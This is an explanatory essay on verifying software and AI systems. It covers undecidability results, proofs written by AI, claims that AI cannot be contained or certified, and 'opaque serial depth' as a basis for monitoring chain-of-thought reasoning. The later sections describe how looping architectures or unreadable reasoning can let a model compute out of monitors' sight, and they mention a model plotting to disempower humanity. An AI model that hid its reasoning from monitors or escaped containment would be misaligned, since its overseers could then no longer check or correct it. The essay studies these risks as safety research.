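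Both theorems rule out a single procedure that takes any program as input, always finishes and is always right. A checker can meet any two of these conditions. They also do not make any particular program uncheckable, since a program that one checker cannot handle may be easy for another.

They also assume unlimited memory. A program with b bits of memory has only 2^b possible states, so if it runs for more than 2^b steps without stopping, it has repeated a state and will never stop. The halting problem is therefore solvable in principle for real computers, but this method may need about 10^2466 steps for a program with one kilobyte of memory.

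### Analysers that may answer "don't know"

One way around Rice's theorem is to let the checker be unsure. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot published a general method, abstract interpretation, that runs a program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. The simplest description is an interval. Suppose x is a sensor reading between 0 and 100, and a program computes

y = 2x + 10

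z = 1000 / y

The analyser works out that y lies in [10, 210]. The interval doesn't contain 0, so the division is safe for every reading.

Loops require an extra step. Suppose a program sets i to 0 and, while i < 100, writes to place i of an array with places 0 to 99, then adds 1 to i. The analyser first computes the interval [0, 0] for i, then [0, 1], then [0, 2]. Instead of following the loop to its end, it provisionally sets the upper limit to infinity, giving [0, ∞). The program enters the loop only if i < 100, so i lies in [0, 99] inside the loop and every write is within the array. Since i starts at 0 and lies in [1, 100] after each addition, the analyser can replace [0, ∞) with [0, 100]. Analysing a loop that ran a billion times would take no more rounds.

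Now suppose the program computes w = x − x + 1 and divides by w. Interval analysis treats the two x's as unrelated, so it gets [−100, 100] for x − x and [−99, 101] for w. The interval for w contains 0, so the analyser warns about a division by zero, although w is always 1. An analyser that tracks relations between variables avoids this false alarm. But by Rice's theorem, any analyser that always finishes and never approves an unsafe program will still raise false alarms on some other safe programs.

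Engineers can tolerate a few false alarms. Astrée, an analyser that Patrick Cousot's team in Paris began developing in 2001, checks C programs for run-time errors such as division by zero and writing outside an array. In 2003 it proved that the Airbus A340's primary flight control software, 132,000 lines long, has no such errors. The analysis took 80 minutes on a PC and raised no false alarms, but only because the team had tailored Astrée to such software. The first version had raised about 1,200 false alarms on an earlier program of the same family. The proof assumed that sensor readings stay within stated ranges, and it didn't cover whether the software flies the plane well. Astrée also required programs without recursion or run-time memory allocation, and such programs are much easier to analyse.

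In 2006, Byron Cook of Microsoft, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko presented Terminator, a tool that addresses the halting problem for Windows device drivers, which can freeze a computer if they loop forever. To prove that a loop ends, Terminator looks for quantities that cannot keep falling forever. In the loop above, 100 − i is a whole number that falls by 1 on every pass and never drops below 0, so the loop must end. Terminator could analyse more than 20,000 lines of driver code without help from the programmer, though it sometimes failed to find a proof or ran out of time. It also treated the program's numbers as ordinary integers, which is not always accurate. A loop that adds 1 to i as long as i ≤ 255 ends for ordinary integers, but in an 8-bit variable 255 + 1 wraps around to 0 and the loop never ends.

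### Proofs written alongside the code

For deeper properties, people usually have to supply part of the proof. In Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, the programmer does this by adding annotations to the code. For the array loop, one annotation might be that i always lies between 0 and 100. The verifier then only has to check that this holds at the start and that each pass preserves it. It makes these checks with SMT solvers, which extend SAT solvers with arithmetic. Finding the right annotation can be hard, and according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), most software developers lack the background in logic to write one.

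The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that its C code follows a mathematical specification on every input. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or about 435 lines of code per person-year. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later work also checked the compiled program, so the compiler no longer had to be assumed correct.

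Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models would reduce the effort of verifying programs, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the company Theorem.

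The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs through a chosen entry point and watch for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic turned each test into a precise claim that, for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them. Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, and the small core of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, verified them. The work took a few weeks. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs it could not prove, so the 239 are the successes and not a random sample.

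The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A compiled program with 18,000 instructions required about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

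These guarantees hold inside a model of the computer that covers single-threaded programs on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and leaves out hardware faults. Most PCs use x86 processors, whose instruction set is harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what is probably the first published proof that covers a whole x86 program running on Linux, including the standard C library it contains.

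Bugs can still occur in code that a proof doesn't cover. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the software that the verified program ran on.

### Claims that AI cannot be certified

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied the halting problem to AI. They imagined a containment procedure that decides whether running a program P on an input x would harm people. For any P and x, one can write a new program that runs P on x and then does something harmful. If P itself does no harm, the new program is harmful exactly when P stops on x, so the procedure would solve the halting problem. They assumed that a superintelligence could run any program, and concluded that containing it with certainty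 is impossible in principle.

In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) extended the argument to agents that run code. Their example is an agent that starts a harmless program and requests a dangerous one only if the first finishes. Predicting whether such an agent is safe on a given input would again require solving the halting problem. They also proved that every procedure for predicting safety is wrong about some agent, namely one that runs the procedure on its own description and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

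*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about goals. For any program P and input x, it describes a system that pursues its assigned goal while simulating P on x in the background, one instruction per step. If the simulation finishes, the system switches permanently to another goal. The system therefore keeps its original goal forever if and only if P never halts on x. Since no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether the program halts, none can decide for every such system whether it will keep its goal.

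The headline of Rijo (2026), *No algorithm can certify AI agents keep their goals, SUSTech paper argues*, omits two conditions of the theorem: the algorithm must work for every system in the class, and the guarantee must last forever. Li and colleagues acknowledge both. In their setting, simulation can check any fixed number of steps, and the theorem doesn't cover restricted classes of systems or checkers that may abstain.

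*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can always tell whether a self-modifying program will keep a given property after its next change to itself. The paper adds that this doesn't make such systems unsafe. A system could, for example, accept only changes that come with a checked proof that the property survives. It would reject some harmless changes for lack of a proof, and it would no longer have the unrestricted freedom to modify itself that the theorem assumes.

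### One designed system is not every program

All these papers are open to the reply that nobody needs to certify every possible program. Rice's theorem applies to "never divides by zero" as much as to "never harms anyone", yet the static analyzer Astrée proved that the A340's flight control software never divides by zero. If undecidability ruled out certifying an AI system, it would also have ruled out that proof.

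Gabriel Melo and colleagues developed this reply in *Machines That Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2025). They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose building AI from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, combining them in ways that preserve the proof, and requiring that the system always stop after finitely many steps.

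Making an agent stop is much easier than preserving alignment when parts are combined. A single forward pass always ends, and limits on tokens and tool running time make the whole agent stop. Interval guarantees combine well, because a chain is safe if each part accepts every value the previous part can produce. But Franco and Gershenson argue that safety in general doesn't combine this way, since agents that are each provably safe can behave dangerously as a group. Melo and colleagues show that the theorems don't rule out a certified AI, but nobody has yet supplied the aligned operations needed to build a capable one.

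The undecidability results matter more where a checker faces arbitrary programs, as it may when an agent writes new code for every task. Rice's theorem rules out a filter that stops every dangerous program and lets every harmless one through. A filter can still stop every dangerous program, if only by blocking everything, but it will also block some harmless code. How often it does so depends on the code that agents actually write. In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code, in which whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof that it obeys the safety rules. The receiving computer only has to check the proof. Claude's no-crash proofs suggest that AI agents could supply such proofs for some rules.

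Safety becomes decidable under limits on memory and running time, but Franco and Gershenson prove that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including SAT. This is another worst-case result. Checking whether a chip design can ever reach a forbidden state is also PSPACE-complete, and chip makers run such checks routinely, although the tools fail on some designs.

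None of these theorems is a reason to prefer human checkers to automatic ones. Li and colleagues argue that human judgment is indispensable, but they note that a checker could overcome their halting result only by doing something no computer can do, and that it would take a separate argument to show that people can do it. Their case for human judgment rests mainly on who has the authority to set a system's goals.

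Another of their results doesn't involve computability and is probably more useful. If two runs of an agent leave identical records, but the agent kept to its goal in only one of them, no monitor that reads only the record can judge both runs correctly. For example, a coding agent may update a service through an alias that points to the wrong machine, and its log will look the same as if the alias were correct. A monitor could tell the two cases apart if it also had the machine's confirmed identity.

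Li and colleagues also calculate how far apart checks can be if each step is right with probability p. To keep p^L, the chance of L correct steps in a row, at or above a target τ, the checks can be at most

ln τ / ln p

steps apart, rounded down. With a target of 50%, that is 13 steps at p = 95% and 68 steps at p = 99%. Only measurement can supply p, and the halting problem plays no part in the calculation.

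### Neural networks are hard to verify in practice too

A trained network always stops, so the halting problem doesn't prevent us from checking it, but exact verification is still very hard. It usually means proving that the output meets some condition for every input in a region. Most work concerns networks of ReLU units, which compute max(0, z), so each unit is either "off", with output 0, or "on", with output z. If we know which units are on, the network is linear and linear programming can check the condition. But a network with 300 ReLU units has up to 2^300 combinations of on and off units, or about 2 × 10^90. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete by translating 3-SAT into it.

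As with delivery routes, practical tools combine bounds with splitting into cases. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a small network computes

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b

Interval analysis puts a and b in [0, 1] and y in [0, 2], which is too loose to prove that y never exceeds 1. Splitting on a single unit gives the proof, because b is 0 when x is at least 0, a is 0 when x is at most 0, and y is at most 1 in both cases. The number of cases can double with each additional uncertain unit.

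Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 ReLU units and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Verification tools have improved a lot since then. By 2023 the field's annual competition included an image classifier with 138 million weights, but tools only had to show that very small changes to particular photographs would not alter its answer. Large language models have many billions of weights, and a useful guarantee would have to cover an enormous variety of prompts.

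Image classifiers also show that networks that are easy to verify have so far been less accurate. The more accurate ones usually have no proof of robustness, only a record of failed attacks. The leading defended CIFAR-10 classifier resists standard attacks on about 75% of images. In 2022, Bohang Zhang and colleagues trained a network that provably resists every change within the limit used for those attacks, but only on about 40% of images.

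Verifying neural networks is hard in both theory and practice, but NP-completeness alone doesn't explain the practical difficulty. SAT is also NP-complete, yet solvers can handle large industrial formulas. The difference is probably because engineers build chips and programs from separate parts with known purposes, whereas training adjusts all of a network's weights together. The designers of the seL4 kernel also wrote it with the aim of proving it correct.

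Even a successful proof depends on its model of the network. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real hardware rounds numbers. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to construct adversarial examples for networks that a verifier had certified as robust.

Verification can also prove a failure rate if the network is small enough. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. Running the network on every possible list proves its exact accuracy. They also found shorter proofs that relied on understanding how the network works, though these generally gave weaker guarantees. Unlike an expressivity bound, such a proof applies to one set of weights and concerns average accuracy over a stated set of inputs. Nobody knows how to do the same for a full-size language model.

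A developer can verify the software around the network instead of the network itself. If a verified program prevents an agent from writing outside one folder, the guarantee holds whatever the model outputs, as long as the hardware and the rest of the system behave as assumed. But the guarantee wouldn't cover harm caused by someone following the agent's bad advice.

### Writing down what "aligned" means

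A proof needs a specification. Drawing on their work at a verification company, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) observe in *The proof is in the spec* that specifications become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. For crashes, Anthropic could take the specification from existing tests. For zlib in the Linux kernel, it used the published standard for the file format. It also had Claude write an interpreter for part of Python and prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language. The proof did not show that this description matched the real Python, so the team had to test that by running more than 1.7 million random programs through both Claude's interpreter and the real one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

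Alignment has no published standard and no reference program to compare an agent with. A rule such as "never harm anyone" would have to define harm in terms of the text and commands that an agent outputs, but the same e-mail may help one reader and ruin another. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Franco and Gershenson describe a program that Alice and Bob both consider safe because neither sees any effect, even though it hurts Eve. They call danger more of an ethical and philosophical problem than a computational one, and their proofs assume that someone has defined which programs are dangerous. Alfonseca and colleagues also take the notion of harm as given.

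Even if developers could solve the halting problem, they would still have to decide which properties of an AI system to check. For narrower rules, such as never sending a customer's data outside the company, they can often write the specification now, which leaves the usual difficulty of finding a proof.

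## A depth limit used as a safety argument

Some researchers use theoretical limits to argue that agents must fail or that nobody can certify them, but some safety researchers find one of these limits reassuring. A transformer can do only a limited amount of sequential work in a forward pass. If a task needs much more, the model has to write down intermediate steps, which people or monitoring software can read. On this view, a model cannot work out a long plan without leaving a record of it.

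*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, March 2026) proposes a way to quantify this limit. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without a readable intermediate step, such as a token of text.

### Counting steps between tokens

The measure treats a model as a circuit. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path. These gates take at most two inputs, while gates in TC0 circuits can take any number. Adding 1,152 numbers therefore takes 11 steps, because the circuit adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. The depth thus depends on the dimensions of an actual network, and the measure doesn't require the input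 to grow without limit.

Opaque serial depth is the longest path between points in the circuit that the person measuring it has marked as readable. For a standard language model, these points are the tokens of the prompt and every token the model writes. In a standard transformer, the longest path between them is one forward pass, however long the text is. The model uses vectors it computed for earlier tokens when it produces a new one, but attention in layer 10 uses only the outputs of layer 9, at the same position or an earlier one. A path can therefore go through the layers only once before it has to pass through a written token.

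Formally, the network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function with a number of gates at most polynomial in the number of weights. The size limit rules out giant lookup tables. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that computes the function within the size limit gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the circuit that follows the network's code.

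Their worked example is Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers and vectors of 1,152 numbers. In 22 of the layers, attention covers only the last 512 tokens. Each of these layers takes 169 steps:

| Part of the layer | Steps |
|---|---|
| Four normalisations, which rescale the vector, at 17 steps each | 68 |
| Attention | 71 |
| Feed-forward network | 28 |
| Two additions to the position's existing vector | 2 |

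The feed-forward network, for instance, takes 1 step to multiply its inputs by weights, 11 to add up 1,152 products, 2 to apply a nonlinear function and another multiplication, 1 to multiply by a second set of weights, and 13 to add up 6,912 products.

In the other four layers, attention covers the whole text. At the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, each takes 181 steps, because two of the sums are longer. The total is

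22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490

where the 48 steps cover looking up the token's vector at the start and scoring the vocabulary at the end. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 27 times as many weights, but its bound is 11,662, only 2.6 times as high.

### Loops and hidden states

The depth rises quickly if a model can pass its internal vectors back to its first layer. Looping a transformer's layers multiplies its depth by the number of loops. In Coconut, an experimental method from Meta, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of writing a token. A thousand of these steps would raise the bound for Gemma 3 1B to about 4.5 million. If a model stores vectors in a memory that it later reads and updates, the network's dimensions no longer limit the depth.

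A small design detail can undermine a depth limit. An ordinary looped transformer limited to ten loops has at most ten times the depth of a single pass. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a version that saves memory by keeping only five sets of stored vectors per token, so the sixth loop overwrites the results of the first. The next token's first loop then reads vectors that have already gone through several loops. Each token can add about five loops to the path of sequential computation, so after 1,000 tokens the path can be about 5,000 loops long.

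This became a practical question in September 2026, when Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) relayed The Information's report that OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, have a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra's depth is still fixed, and the TC0 theorem still covers a single pass.

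*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that Astra uses three or four loops. It finds Pachocki's figure reassuring but warns that a developer can increase the number of loops much more easily than the number of layers. It is unclear how many loops developers would use. A research model called Huginn ran with up to 64 loops, but Loopie, the largest looped model in the published research the post surveys, uses two.

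### Redwood's standard for readable text

The result of the calculation depends heavily on what counts as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues left partly to judgment. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, September 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a stricter rule. Under this rule, a point in the computation counts as readable if the model learned to produce human-understandable material there in its first stage of training, and if its developers haven't since added outputs that lack a human-understandable meaning or changed the model to treat the material as another kind of data. Text, code and images qualify, but internal vectors, invented tokens and blends of several tokens don't.

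The rule classifies text as readable based on where it comes from, so text can count as readable even when nobody can read it. If ordinary reinforcement learning gradually turns a model's reasoning into gibberish, its official depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues chose this rule because it lets a company calculate the depth before training a model. But it also means that we can't conclude from a low depth that the reasoning is legible.

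They also changed the gates, which may now compute any function of two 32-bit values, and capped the circuit at 10^26 gates. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the earlier figure for the same network. Part of the reduction comes from the new gates, since two of the model's 16-bit numbers fit into one 32-bit value, and part from a better circuit, which computes the normalisation factors alongside other work. Depth figures are therefore useful mainly for comparing models when the depth is counted in the same way, and Sheffield and colleagues suggest reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's.

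For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

depth ≈ L · (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. Take 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and 131,072 tokens. The depth is then 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the length of the vectors adds only 320 steps, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. This is why Sheffield and colleagues find that depth closely tracks layer count in open models. It also complicates a finding by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose software gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that mixture-of-experts designs probably reduce depth, but their example also had 28 layers instead of 48.

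Depth has grown slowly. In open models, it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights used per token. If that number grows with the square root of training compute, and compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, per year, doubling every three to four years. No open model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000.

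But a high depth doesn't always mean a lot of hidden reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro performs two 100-step normalisations in each of its 61 layers, which adds 12,200 steps to its depth. Each normalisation works on just 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so the model is very unlikely to do its planning there. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their measure.

### From a depth to a "cannot"

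An upper bound is suited to showing that a model cannot do something because it holds for every setting of the weights, regardless of what the model has learned or whether it is performing at its full ability. A loose bound is still safe to use, because it overestimates how much hidden work the model can do.

But a bound of 4,490 steps rules out a task only if the task needs more than 4,490 steps, and theorists have hardly any way to prove that. In one of the strongest results of this kind, Johan Håstad proved in 1998 that a specially constructed function of n bits needs a depth of about 3 log₂ n with AND, OR and NOT gates, which is about 60 for a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a type of planning problem that shallow circuits probably cannot solve, but that result is conditional and asymptotic, so it gives no number of steps.

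The five-cups problem, the standard example of a task too deep for a single pass, is well within these limits. An arrangement of five cups fits into a 32-bit value, so under the Redwood rules a single gate can merge two moves. Merging 10^26 moves in pairs uses the whole allowance of gates but takes only 87 sequential steps. Gemma 3 1B probably can't track even a modest list of moves in one pass, but that doesn't follow from its depth bound.

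The bound is more informative about long chains of steps with no shortcut. Suppose a model has to apply a cryptographic hash function (a standard way of scrambling data) to a number, then to the result, and so on 10,000 times. Cryptographers assume that nobody can skip rounds, and each round takes at least one step, so a circuit of depth 4,490 could not finish. We don't know whether a dangerous plan is more like the hash chain or the cups.

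Sheffield and colleagues argue that the tasks that worry them most, such as plotting to disempower humanity, seem to require developing a strategy and revising it repeatedly. That is plausible, but it is an intuition about planning. They also accept that models can do some bad things with little hidden reasoning. A model can recommend a fatal dose of a medicine without any plan, because it recalls the wrong number.

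Researchers also disagree about how much depth should cause concern. According to the LessWrong post on Astra, Fabien Roger proposed a threshold of 100,000 sequential operations and counted about 400 in one pass of GPT-3, so the threshold would allow about 250 passes. Geoffrey Irving objected to that threshold, and the post interprets him as saying that a few hundred layers could already be too many. The disagreement is harder to follow because depth is counted in different units. By the formula above, one pass of GPT-3, which has 96 layers, has a depth of about 8,000, compared with Roger's count of 400.

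Even if a task is deep enough to force a model to write, what it writes may be a poor guide to its reasoning. The bound shows only that information has to pass through the tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a readable point is a snapshot of part of the computation and may not explain it.

Only tests can show that written reasoning is informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reading a model's reasoning reveals far more than watching its actions and answers alone, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed, while Pachocki has said that the downward trend has causes unrelated to architecture. In either case, keeping the depth within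 twice that of GPT-4 (2023) was not enough to preserve monitorability.

### What models can do without writing

A more direct approach is to measure what models can do when they have to answer immediately. Redwood Research earlier estimated that the length of the questions models can answer this way, measured by how long they take people, doubles roughly every year, or grows by a factor of 16 over four years. At the rate Sheffield and colleagues project, depth would grow by a factor of only about 2.2 in the same period. The comparison is rough because the depth trend comes from open models, but it suggests that models are learning to do more with each step. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes Astra as much better than its predecessor at working without written reasoning.

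Depth may still matter a lot. The post on Astra cites an estimate from the same research that 1.3 times as many layers is enough to double the time. If depth grows by 22% a year, this would imply a doubling about every 16 months, close to the measured trend. The post warns that the comparison behind the estimate had several confounders. For example, models with more layers usually also have more weights and better training.

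These measurements have problems too. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a simple test can understate a model's ability, because a model asked to answer immediately may not use its full ability. Fine-tuning the model on similar questions might bring out that ability, but it might also add new ability. Developers also can't run the test until the model exists, whereas they can calculate depth from the design.

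Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to report the depth of all their most capable models, including unreleased ones, and to have outsiders verify the figures. In addition or instead, it suggests checking whether a new design improves performance without written reasoning more than its overall improvement would lead one to expect. This check would catch some design changes that barely affect depth.

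### Inability arguments in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest kind is an inability argument, which claims that the system could not cause a certain harm even if it tried. Schulz (2025) expected such arguments to become insufficient as AI systems approach dangerous capability levels, and proposed a two-part safety case. The developer would show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it cannot write out its reasoning, and that monitoring would detect any dangerous capability that depends on written reasoning. The first part is a narrower inability argument, which a depth bound could support if someone also showed that the dangerous task needs more depth than the bound allows.

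In practice, developers and evaluators rely on tests. For example, METR judged that further development of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose low risk from the threats it examined, such as AI systems speeding up AI research. It based this judgment on the model's measured time horizon, an aggressive extrapolation over the next six months, the model's reasoning and information from OpenAI. METR also said it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend. No theorem about transformers would have helped, because METR needed to estimate how fast models would improve at tasks they can already partly do.

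Tests also show when a developer can no longer argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra's depth, whatever it is, did not prevent this, so OpenAI had to base its safety case on safeguards, including stricter isolation and monitoring.

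Failed attempts in a test are much weaker evidence than a proof. If a model fails a dangerous task in all of 300 independent attempts, a developer can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%, but only for attempts like those in the test. A better prompt, a new tool or further training could change the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly notes that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". A depth bound covers all prompts and any further training, as long as the network's design and number of loops stay the same. Unlike the test, though, the bound concerns only a number of steps, not the dangerous task itself.

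A developer can't assume a test result holds for the next model just because the depth is unchanged, since models have kept getting better at answering without written reasoning while depth has grown slowly. A large increase in depth is a more useful signal. If a new design lets a model take 1,000 hidden steps where the old one had to write 1,000 tokens, the developer knows before training begins that tests of what the old model could do in a single pass are a poor guide to the new one.
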